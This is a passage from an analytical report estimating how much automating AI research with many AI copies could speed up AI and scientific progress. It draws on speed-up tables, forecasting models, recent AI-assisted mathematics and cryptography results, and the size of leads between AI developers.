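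Public figures on compute allocation, of the kind Anthropic has proposed, could settle much of this. Monthly figures for experiment compute since 2024 would show directly whether it grew faster after October 2025.

### What the measurements imply about proportional returns

These figures can give a rough estimate of the exponent that links research labour to software progress. The estimate again assumes that Anthropic's overall pace has doubled and that software used to contribute half of its progress. AI labour then made software progress 2.6 times as fast if it caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, or 1.9 times as fast if it caused 44 per cent, as Tadepalli calculates. The table combines these two speedups with three estimates of how much AI raised research labour.

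| Estimate of labour uplift | Size | Exponent if AI labour caused 80% | Exponent if it caused 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's central estimate, from code | 2.5 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Only the top-left cell of the table shows proportional returns, and its combination of figures is hard to believe. Kwa's labour estimate covers the spring and is low because it leaves out everything AI does besides coding. METR's measure of progress runs to October, so comparing the two makes the exponent too high. Using the polls probably makes it too low, because people overstate their gains. An exponent between 0.4 and 0.7 seems most plausible, a range that includes Greenblatt's guess of 0.55. If Anthropic's true acceleration was closer to 1.4, every exponent in the table would be lower.

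These exponents apply to making every researcher faster. Adding researchers brings further losses, so the exponent for extra copies has to be multiplied by λ. At λ = 0.5, an exponent of 0.4 to 0.7 becomes 0.2 to 0.35. For example, even the highest estimates of researcher uplift at any company are far below the 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run its coding models.

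The measurements also cover only a small part of the range that matters. A low elasticity of substitution puts a low ceiling on what extra labour can do, and the Cobb-Douglas formula has no ceiling, but with only ten times the labour they still predict fairly similar speed-ups. METR's uncertainty is much wider than the gap between the two predictions, so Anthropic's record so far is consistent with both.

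## How fast AI progress could become

Duplicated work and limited experiments would both reduce how much a million copies speed up AI progress. With a parallel exponent (λ) of 0.5, which accounts for the duplicated work, a million copies supply a thousand times the effective research labour of one. If experiment compute stays fixed and software progress rises with labour to the power 0.55, progress becomes 1,000^0.55, or about 45, times as fast.

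But that is the speed-up over a single researcher, and leading AI companies already employ many. For a company with 1,000 equally good researchers, a million copies raise research labour only 32-fold, which makes progress 6.7 times as fast. The table shows both comparisons for three sets of values, and then with one value changed at a time.

| Case | λ | Labour exponent | Speed-up over one researcher | Speed-up over 1,000 researchers |
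|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Central | 0.5 | 0.55 | 45 | 6.7 |
| Optimistic | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2,300 | 48 |
| Only λ changes | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.55 | 10 to 440 | 3.1 to 21 |
| Only the labour exponent changes | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 8 to 126 | 2.8 to 11 |
| Nine times fewer or more copies | 0.5 | 0.55 | 24 to 82 | 3.7 to 12 |

The company's speed-up depends most on the parallel exponent. Varying that exponent over its plausible range changes the speed-up nearly sevenfold, compared with fourfold for the labour exponent and a little over threefold for the number of copies.

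If labour can achieve only so much without more experiments, that would mainly lower the optimistic estimate. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between labour and experiments, and the exponents as labour's starting shares, the optimistic speed-up falls from 48 to about 24 and the central one from 6.7 to 5.

Forethought's model, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from a similar initial speed-up, with a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32. Most of their methods gave between 10 and 28. One method used interviews for *AI 2027* in which researchers expected a tenfold cut in compute to slow them by only 40 per cent. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements. Their estimate only weakly supports the 6.7 here, since they assumed nearly the same exponents.

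These figures are for software alone. If software used to provide half of AI progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, a 6.7-fold speedup in software progress would make overall AI progress about 3.9 times as fast.

### A large jump can fade and a small one can grow

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) distinguishes the initial speed-up from what happens afterwards, including whether progress accelerates, how fast it eventually gets and where it levels off. The number of copies mainly affects the initial speed-up. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to research (*r*).

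Suppose a company's software used to double in efficiency every three months, and its progress suddenly becomes eight times faster. If its *r* is 0.6, then with the exponents in Davidson and Houlden's model, the first doubling takes 11 days and each later one takes 15 per cent longer than the last. Progress slows to its old pace after about a year and a half.

The second company gets only a twofold jump, but its *r* is 2.4. Its first doubling takes about six weeks, and each later one takes 11 per cent less time than the last. After about ten months it has overtaken the first company and is improving eight times as fast as it did before automation, while the first company has slowed to 1.6 times its own pre-automation pace. This assumes that neither company gets close to the limits of what software can do.

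Here *r* already allows for a fixed stock of chips. Most published estimates don't, and they have to clear a higher bar. If experiment compute stays fixed and research output rises with labour to the power *a*, the growth rate of software efficiency (*A*) becomes:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*a* × λ − β)

Progress now accelerates only if *a* × λ is larger than β, so *r* = λ/β has to be above 1/*a* instead of 1. With *a* = 0.55, the threshold is about 1.8. It rises to 3.3 if *a* is 0.3 and falls to 1.4 if *a* is 0.7. Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models is the only central estimate of *r* for AI itself that is above 1.8. The threshold would be lower if better software also made each copy a better researcher.

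The result would still be large without reaching it. Take the central case with an *r* of 1.4, and suppose that efficiency previously doubled every 4.5 months, the rate Chan and colleagues use. After the 6.7-fold jump, the first doubling takes about 20 days and each later one takes 6 per cent longer. Despite this slowdown, the company gets ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, in about nine months, compared with nearly four years at the old pace.

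### What the forecasting models assume

Forecasters have built fuller models of this process. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the rest of the economy. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in November 2026 after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the change.

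| Model | What it covers | Key assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI improving its own software on fixed compute | labour can replace experiments without a ceiling | about 60% chance of at least three years' progress in one year, about 20% for ten |
| Chan and colleagues | the same loop, starting from today's pace | neither compute nor data limits progress | ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years |
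| Davidson and colleagues | many fields of research and the economy | fields help one another, and growth pays for more research | a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of other research |
| Ord | the mathematics of repeated improvement | each round takes time | faster than exponential growth is possible without a singularity |
| Lifland and colleagues | the path from today's AI to superhuman researchers | AI's research judgement keeps improving along with overall progress | a superhuman AI researcher probably arrives in 2027 |

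In Davidson and Houlden's model, three years of progress is roughly the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The forecast depends heavily on their median *r* of 1.2. To reach it, they started from 1.4 for image recognition, doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they reduced it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because software would have used up more of its potential by 2030. Without the doubling for capability, the final figure would be about 0.6, and progress in the median case would slow down instead of accelerating.

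Davidson and Houlden's model also includes a limit on how good software can get, which they estimate at 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first fully automated researchers. The first two to six would make training as efficient as human learning. The other four to ten would come from surpassing that efficiency, for example with better-chosen data, though they acknowledge a fair amount of guesswork in this part. They conclude that a year of progress at ten times the recent pace is possible, but that 30 times would take a major change in how AI works.

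Chan and colleagues' estimate of a year and a half depends on their unusually high λ of 1.40. With a λ of 0.5 and the same *r*, reaching ten times today's pace would take about 44 months. But they leave out the initial jump. If progress started 6.7 times as fast, a further tenfold acceleration would take two and a half to seven months, provided experiment compute kept up.

A "singularity" in these models is a particular date on which the formula goes to infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and shows that very fast growth doesn't require it. Suppose each round of research takes a month and squares a system's score. A score of 2 would grow to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 in four months. It would eventually outgrow any exponential but still be finite on every date.

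Lifland and colleagues count AI systems as superhuman researchers if a company would rather keep only those systems than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the forecaster in the group who expected the fastest progress, had previously given a 50 per cent chance that such systems would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters in the group now think they will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They calculate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress by as much as *AI 2027* described for five months later.

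This forecast is sensitive to how quickly AI's research judgement improves. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the group's model that separates two kinds of judgement. The first is predicting whether a gain in a small test will carry over to a large model, which the company can check and so train its AI to do better. The second is telling whether a higher score means the model is more useful, which is much harder to check. If both improve quickly, AI that outperforms the top human experts arrives in June 2027 in the model. If the second improves a sixth as fast, it arrives in February 2029. There is little evidence for either rate.

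### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops through which AI can speed up its own development. AI systems can write better AI software, design better chips, or help build more chip factories and the machines inside them. Each gives the developer more or better AI workers, which can then work on the next improvement.

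The delays range from hours to years. A company can start using better instructions for its copies within hours, but training a new model may take months. A finished chip design takes months to manufacture, and a new manufacturing process can take years to develop. Building a factory also takes years, although capable robots might shorten this.

The slower loops are more likely to sustain accelerating progress by themselves. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance at about 50 per cent for the software loop, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. This makes sense because each doubling of chip research has historically produced five or more doublings of computing per dollar, far more than most estimates for AI software. Chip production can also grow without new ideas, since a second factory can produce as many chips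 as the first.

The loops also support one another, because more chips allow more experiments, which the software loop lacks when compute is fixed. With a labour exponent of 0.55, experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45, so tripling experiment compute in a year would make software progress about 1.6 times as fast. That would offset much of the slowdown in the central case. A software explosion could therefore begin to slow, then speed up again when new chips arrive.

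In the economic model by Davidson and colleagues, higher output pays for more research, and progress in each field raises productivity in the others. Because of this support between fields, a singularity in their simulation needs only 5 per cent automation outside software. But the result also depends on how quickly improvements spread between fields and how quickly companies invest their earnings, and chip factories slow down both.

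### Data and retraining

Copies can write a training program quickly, but they also need data to train the next model on. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet text will probably not grow fast enough to keep AI improving even at today's pace. People can also write examples for a model to imitate, but they may struggle to do so once the model is better than they are.

Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts, a computer checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the results. AI research suits this approach fairly well because copies can change a program, run it and measure the improvement. In biology, the feedback comes from slower and more expensive experiments. ronbodkin quotes Tom Reed's argument that for most fields outside programming, the necessary data will come only from using AI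 throughout the economy. If that is right, a software explosion could produce superhuman AI researchers and mathematicians long before superhuman managers or generals.

Training takes time as well. If a training run lasts three months and software progress is ten times its old pace, the company discovers two and a half years' worth of improvements during the run, so the new model is badly out of date by the time it is ready.

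The company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving the AI. In a version of their model that includes retraining, Davidson and Houlden assume that the length of a training run has to halve each time the pace of progress doubles. They estimate that when progress is accelerating, software has to double about five times before the pace doubles. Using one more doubling to shorten training raises this to six, so progress accelerates somewhat more slowly. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changes, partly because allowing for retraining also makes progress slow down more gradually when *r* is below 1.

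This assumes that shorter training runs work just as well. A tenfold speed-up would mean cutting a three-month run to nine days. Companies can also improve an existing model with further training and better tools instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. If runs have a minimum useful length, that would also limit how short Ord's rounds of improvement could be.

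### The argument from the slowest step

Many economists are sceptical for the more general reason that when the steps of a job can't replace one another, speeding up most of them makes the rest more important. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and Philippe Aghion and colleagues concluded from it that explosive growth would require full automation. The same effect might limit AI research if people still had to choose research directions or approve large training runs.

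Tadepalli argues that full automation isn't necessary if the share of work that only people can do shrinks fast enough. In the paper's main estimate, each doubling of cumulative research shrinks that share by a factor of about 2.5. This raises the ceiling set by human work about 11-fold, and a twofold rise would be enough to keep progress from slowing. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation moves fast enough. But both results assume that automation continues at a steady rate through the hardest tasks. A single task that stayed beyond AI for five years would break that assumption, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks might do so.

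Sceptics' forecasts of an intelligence explosion have moved closer to those of people who expect one soon. Ege Erdil, who has long argued that a shortage of compute would stop a software explosion early, gives about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), both think the gap is not huge and that the world needs a plan either way. They differ more on what happens if there is no explosion soon, since Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

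Other forecasters also shortened their timelines after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. Many of these people were reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

### Extrapolating from 2026

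Cotra draws the most dramatic conclusion from METR's findings. If better AI keeps speeding up the researchers who build the next AI, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year." Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and Cotra thinks the company already has.

A simple version of the extrapolation gives a slightly longer time. Suppose Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old pace, and this pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The next two years' worth would take 12 months, the following two would take six, and the two after that would take three. Superintelligence would arrive within a year only if it were no more than about two years away at the old pace, or if the acceleration compounded faster than this.

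Some evidence already goes against that pattern. Since October 2025, Anthropic has made about two years' worth of progress at the faster pace, but its public scores show no clear second doubling. METR's estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it included newer internal models, so some compounding may have begun, but a difference that small could easily be noise.

Several other things could make the extrapolation wrong. If the acceleration came mostly from a new training method, AI may not be contributing enough for the acceleration to compound. If much of it came from extra experiment compute, Anthropic would have to keep increasing the growth rate of its research compute, which gets harder as it runs out of chips to move from other uses. Ideas will also keep getting harder to find. METR measured well-specified tasks, so the scores could keep accelerating while research judgement improved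 much more slowly.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so these objections may take effect too late to prevent a large speed-up. Anthropic's 2027 models will test this fairly directly. If progress compounds as in the simple version, the company should be moving at about four times its old pace by the end of that year. If it is still moving at close to twice its old pace, that would suggest that the growing difficulty of research was cancelling out the extra help from AI.

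## Research outside AI: cheap checks and slow experiments

Faster AI research would not by itself give anyone power over rivals. Much of that power would have to come from better weapons, medicines, chips and software, so premise 5 depends on how much extra researchers would speed up those fields. Fields differ most in the time and money needed to find out whether an idea works. Copies can try a thousand approaches to a theorem in a day and discard the ones that fail. They can also come up with a thousand ideas for a drug in a day, but learning which ones help patients takes years.

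Amdahl's formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose copies can share all the thinking in a project, and tests take up a fraction *s* of its length today. The elasticity of the project's speed with respect to research labour then starts at 1 − *s*, and extra labour can make the project at most 1/*s* times as fast. If tests take 1 per cent of the time, the elasticity starts at 0.99 and the project can become at most 100 times as fast. If tests take 90 per cent, the elasticity starts at 0.1 and the project can become at most about 1.1 times as fast.

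The waiting times below are approximate. AI research would fall somewhere in the middle, because training a model to test an idea can take hours or months.

| Field | How researchers test an idea | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | try the attack on a copy of the program | seconds to hours |
| Mathematics | have a computer check a formal proof | minutes to hours |
| Protein design | make the protein and measure what it binds to | weeks |
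| Chip manufacture | run silicon wafers through a factory | months |
| Weapons | build a prototype and fire it or fly it | months to years |
| Drugs | treat patients and follow their health | years |

Easy checks also provide training data, so the copies themselves tend to be better in fields that have them. In a June 2026 progress report, METR found that when progress was easy to verify, AI agents could complete projects that take experts days or weeks, but that they were significantly weaker on other projects.

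### Mathematics since May 2026

Mathematics has sped up more than AI research has. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of mathematics papers. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians solved about 1 per cent of the top 300 each year. In the six months after May 2026, 95 of the 300 were solved, which would have taken over 25 years at the old rate. Progress sped up by a factor of between 39 and 96, depending on the problems' rank. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had only doubled in speed by October.

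The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that describes the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November, found with the company's Claude models and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checking program accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes and another in under four.

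Understanding the proof is much harder than checking it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge admitted most of it was probably unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein has since confirmed a version with only 76,000 lines of Lean, which should be easier to understand. Until people understand the ideas, they can rely on the theorem but can't easily apply the proof's methods to other problems, which copies might be able to do sooner.

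### More copies or a better model?

These results would be good evidence for the argument about copies if they showed that running more copies helped. For most of them, the published details are too sparse to tell.

| Result (2026) | Computing effort | Agents | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, August | 31 million output tokens | about 60 | encouragement from a non-mathematician |
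| Navier–Stokes, September | about $2.7 million, by Binder's estimate | about 10,000 | staff chose the problems |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, November | not given; proof found on day three | more than one, number not given | two people led the project; their part in the run is unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | not disclosed | not disclosed | an expert chose the approach |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, December | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |

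The August result came from an attempt to settle the Riemann hypothesis itself. Anthropic says Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to try. It generated 650 ideas, all of which failed. Told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which raised the known minimum proportion of the zeta function's relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

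The agents had an easy way to reject bad ideas. According to Anthropic's account of the session, the coordinator told each subagent to test its argument on a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to be false. If the argument worked there too, it had to contain a mistake. The subagents may well have helped, but the second attempt also had more time and the record of what had failed. The 31 million tokens represent about 100 hours of human work, at 300,000 tokens per hour, so a single copy could have produced them fairly quickly.

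The full proof in November involved a different kind of human help. In the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power went into the proof. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a model and an expert can do together, but not strong evidence of how much extra copies would add.

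The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is similar. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its own research system on instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day and later improved the result twice. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, says he doesn't know how much the research system contributed compared with the model. He also suspects that OpenAI had tried the problem before October and failed. If so, the choice of model or the way PSI organised it probably mattered, since OpenAI had plenty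 of chips.

Navier–Stokes is the best candidate for a problem that took a huge number of copies. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, which summarises OpenAI's figures, the 10,000 agents communicated within their group and had a solution after roughly 88 hours, or up to 100 years of agent time. Binder estimates that the solution took about 24,000 times as much computation as the average of nine other solved problems. But OpenAI had decided to try its model on all the Millennium Prize problems then open, including the Riemann hypothesis, and announced solving only Navier–Stokes. Its figures don't show how many agents worked on the others, so the number of agents may not explain why this one was solved.

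An AI company could find out fairly cheaply how much extra agents add. Binder puts the average cost of solving one of the nine other problems at about $110, roughly the cost of running one human-speed copy for a month at the earlier estimate of $1,300 a year. The company could give the same model a hundred such problems and vary only the number of agents and the total number of tokens.

Extra copies have a clearer advantage when there are many separate problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. On unrelated problems, the number of solutions could rise almost in proportion to the number of copies until the tractable problems ran out. The cost per success could still be misleading. OpenAI reported solving ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each, but Willison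 noted that the company didn't report how many attempts had failed.

### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) describes the flaws as mathematical and not an immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" standards don't share them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies won't publish their methods, so outsiders can't separate the effect of more copies from that of better models.

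Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens when Mythos Preview found other cryptographic weaknesses in July, and that it instructed the model not to settle for easy findings. The December discoveries may have cost much more or much less.

Two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that their models became good enough at about the same time. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes a similar coincidence with the VP versus VNP problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. Both companies released proofs on the same day in November. But both may also have used huge numbers of copies, so this is only weak evidence that model quality mattered more than the number of copies.

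Replacing the weak cryptography takes longer than finding the flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to the new standards over several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Copies can help rewrite software, but someone still has to replace old devices and make sure systems run by different organisations keep working together.

### METR's study of discovery rates

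Famous successes could give a false impression of how much research has sped up overall. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI with them. It plotted each data series over time and looked for a steeper slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR's staff checked what they could.

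- **Software security: a sharp acceleration.** OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities by 5 August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Firefox went from 210 to 342 by 4 August.
- **Mathematics: some acceleration.** New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but paper counts say little about value. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, which METR considered weak evidence.
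- **Algorithms: no clear acceleration.** METR examined seven series, including the chess program Stockfish, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and the theoretical speed of multiplying matrices. Only two included contributions from AI, and neither showed a clear change in slope.

The security result comes closest to showing that more copies bring more discoveries. METR suggests that heavy spending on AI searches may explain the rise, which would fit the steady rate at which Anthropic's 45 agents found flaws. But the most serious flaws increased less than minor ones. METR also cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that reported vulnerabilities rose 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 from the previous half-year, while those known to have been exploited rose only 10 per cent. Exploitation often comes months later, so that gap may narrow.

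The algorithms result suggests that easy checking is not enough to speed up research. A chess program can play 20,000 test games without any human effort, and training the small language model takes minutes, yet neither field had clearly sped up. METR says companies may have spent less on these problems, models may be worse at them, or companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret. Some of these programs may also be close to the best possible. Easy checks let copies try many ideas, but the copies still need ideas good enough to pass.

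One of the seven series, the record for matrix multiplication, fell sharply soon afterwards. The number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n* to some power, and researchers had spent decades trying to find the lowest possible exponent. In METR's data, six improvements after 2010 lowered the record by only 0.0024, to 2.371339. In October, OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large. OpenAI then proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent, according to Aaronson's blog post of 25 November. This may not make any real program faster, because the algorithms behind earlier records only help with impractically large matrices. But it shows that a flat trend in August was a poor guide to results by November.

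METR acknowledges that most of its data come from problems whose solutions are easy to check, because those problems have a single number to track. The study provides almost no evidence about chemistry, medicine or engineering.

### Protein designs and a drug trial

Protein design is one field where copies would have to wait for laboratory results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

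At that success rate, a laboratory that tests 20 independent designs has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. It can test all 20 at the same time, so the low success rate adds cost but little delay. A million copies could design proteins much faster than any laboratory could make them, so they would help mainly by choosing better candidates. Binding to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine, which has to reach the right part of the body, have a useful effect there and be safe.

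Rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine found with generative AI, is much further along. Insilico is testing it as a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. On 9 September, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company normally asks for approval. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The drug already exists, so extra copies would have little to design during that time.

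### Which delays more researchers could shorten

Copies could avoid some physical tests by improving simulations. Engineers already simulate a chip's circuits before a factory makes the chip, because they understand the physics well enough to trust the result. Nobody can simulate a patient nearly as well. Copies could build better models of the body, but they would need data from the slow experiments that the models are meant to replace.

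Running tests in parallel also saves time, though usually less than proportionally. Suppose a chip factory must find the right temperature among 1,024 settings, and each test shows whether the right temperature is higher or lower. Testing one setting at a time takes ten rounds, because each test halves the range. Testing 31 settings at once divides the range into 32 parts, so two rounds are enough. The factory runs 31 times as many tests per round but finishes only five times as fast. If a round takes two months, the search still takes four months, however many copies analyse the results.

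Better drug designs could do more for medicine. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, which doctors can recruit sooner. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If copies could raise that to three in ten, trials at the same hospitals would lead to three times as many new medicines, even if each trial took as long as before.

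Some side effects take years to appear, and adding researchers doesn't shorten the wait. Copies could look for early signs that predict later outcomes, but they would need long trials to show that the predictions are reliable. Other delays depend on money and rules. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and the United States authorised it eleven months later. Testing and production took up most of that time, but they went much faster than usual because governments paid for factories in advance and companies overlapped stages they normally do one after another. A government in a hurry could do this again, or accept more risk.

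Weapons research covers nearly the whole range from quick checks to slow experiments. Copies can test a software attack in minutes and a drone's control program in simulation, but a new missile needs flight tests. Some weapons also need materials that take years to produce. Most of the Manhattan Project's budget went on plants for enriching uranium and making plutonium, and only a small part went on the laboratory that designed the bombs. A million more physicists could have improved the bomb designs and perhaps the plants, but workers would still have had to build the plants and run them long enough to make the material.

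## How a lead over rivals grows or closes

A company that designs a better drone gains little if a rival designs an equally good one a month later. Premise 6, that the lead is large and lasts, therefore depends on how fast the leader moves compared with its rivals and how much of its work they can copy.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose the leader automates its research *L* months before a follower, and its progress then becomes *s* times as fast as before. When the follower reaches the point where the leader automated, the leader has already spent *L* months moving at the new speed, so it is ahead by:

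gap = *s* × *L* months of progress at the old pace

With a head start of six months and *s* = 2, roughly the speed-up METR found at Anthropic, the gap is 12 months of progress. With *s* = 10, it is five years.

But at that point the follower automates too. If it then takes the same path as the leader, it reaches every later milestone six months after the leader did. The gap in capability therefore always equals the leader's progress over the last six months. In this invented example, the leader starts at ten times the old pace and then slows down. Progress is measured in months at the old pace, counted from the point of automation.

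| Months since the leader automated | Leader's pace over the last six months | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10× | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 12 | 6× | 96 | 60 | 36 |
| 18 | 3× | 114 | 96 | 18 |
| 24 | 1× | 120 | 114 | 6 |

The gap peaks at five years' worth of progress and falls by 40 per cent within the next six months. If progress kept accelerating instead, the gap would keep widening, although the follower would still be only six months behind on the calendar.

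Followers rarely take exactly the same path as the leader. A follower with fewer chips will take longer to reach the same point, while one that can copy the leader's methods may reach it sooner.

### How far apart the developers are

We calculated the first three lags in the table from the release dates and scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index, counting how long each follower took to match a score that a leader had already reached. The others are Epoch's own averages, including an estimate from October 2025 and a comparison of China and the United States. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

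| Follower | Leader | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | April 2026 | just under 2 months |
| Meta (Muse Spark) | OpenAI and Anthropic | April 2026 | 2 months |
| Moonshot, a Chinese company (Kimi K2.6) | Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | April 2026 | 5 months |
| Best open-weight models | best closed models | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Best open-weight models | best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
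| Best Chinese models | best American models | since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

The American companies were so close that their order is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score of the models above in late April, but its margin of error overlapped with Muse Spark's. Since then, the same companies have made several discoveries at nearly the same time, including the VP versus VNP proofs and the weaknesses in cryptography.

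A calendar lag changes slowly, so the small rise in the open-weight lag, from three months to four, is hard to interpret. Suppose the frontier doubled its pace in October 2025 while a follower three months behind kept its old pace. Seven months later, the follower would be only five months behind. We therefore can't tell from the published lags whether the followers have sped up as well.

News reports usually give the gap between China and the United States as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index in April. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, which it also called a record low.

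These percentages are a poor guide to how far apart models are in time. On Epoch's scale, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is only 21 per cent behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out more than three years later. The choice of tests matters too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examined the results that Moonshot published in July for its Kimi K3 model. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

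All of these comparisons use models the public can test. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the companies have more powerful models internally, and guesses that they run their AI with something like 10,000 times as much compute as an outside user. There is no public estimate of the internal lead in months. If a company's staff get a model five months before its release, and a rival matches it four months after release, the rival is nine months behind. The gap is smaller if the rival also uses its best model internally before releasing it.

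### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to use ideas that others have published. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Even a secret idea can spread once others know it works. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar results on mathematics and programming, and published its method.

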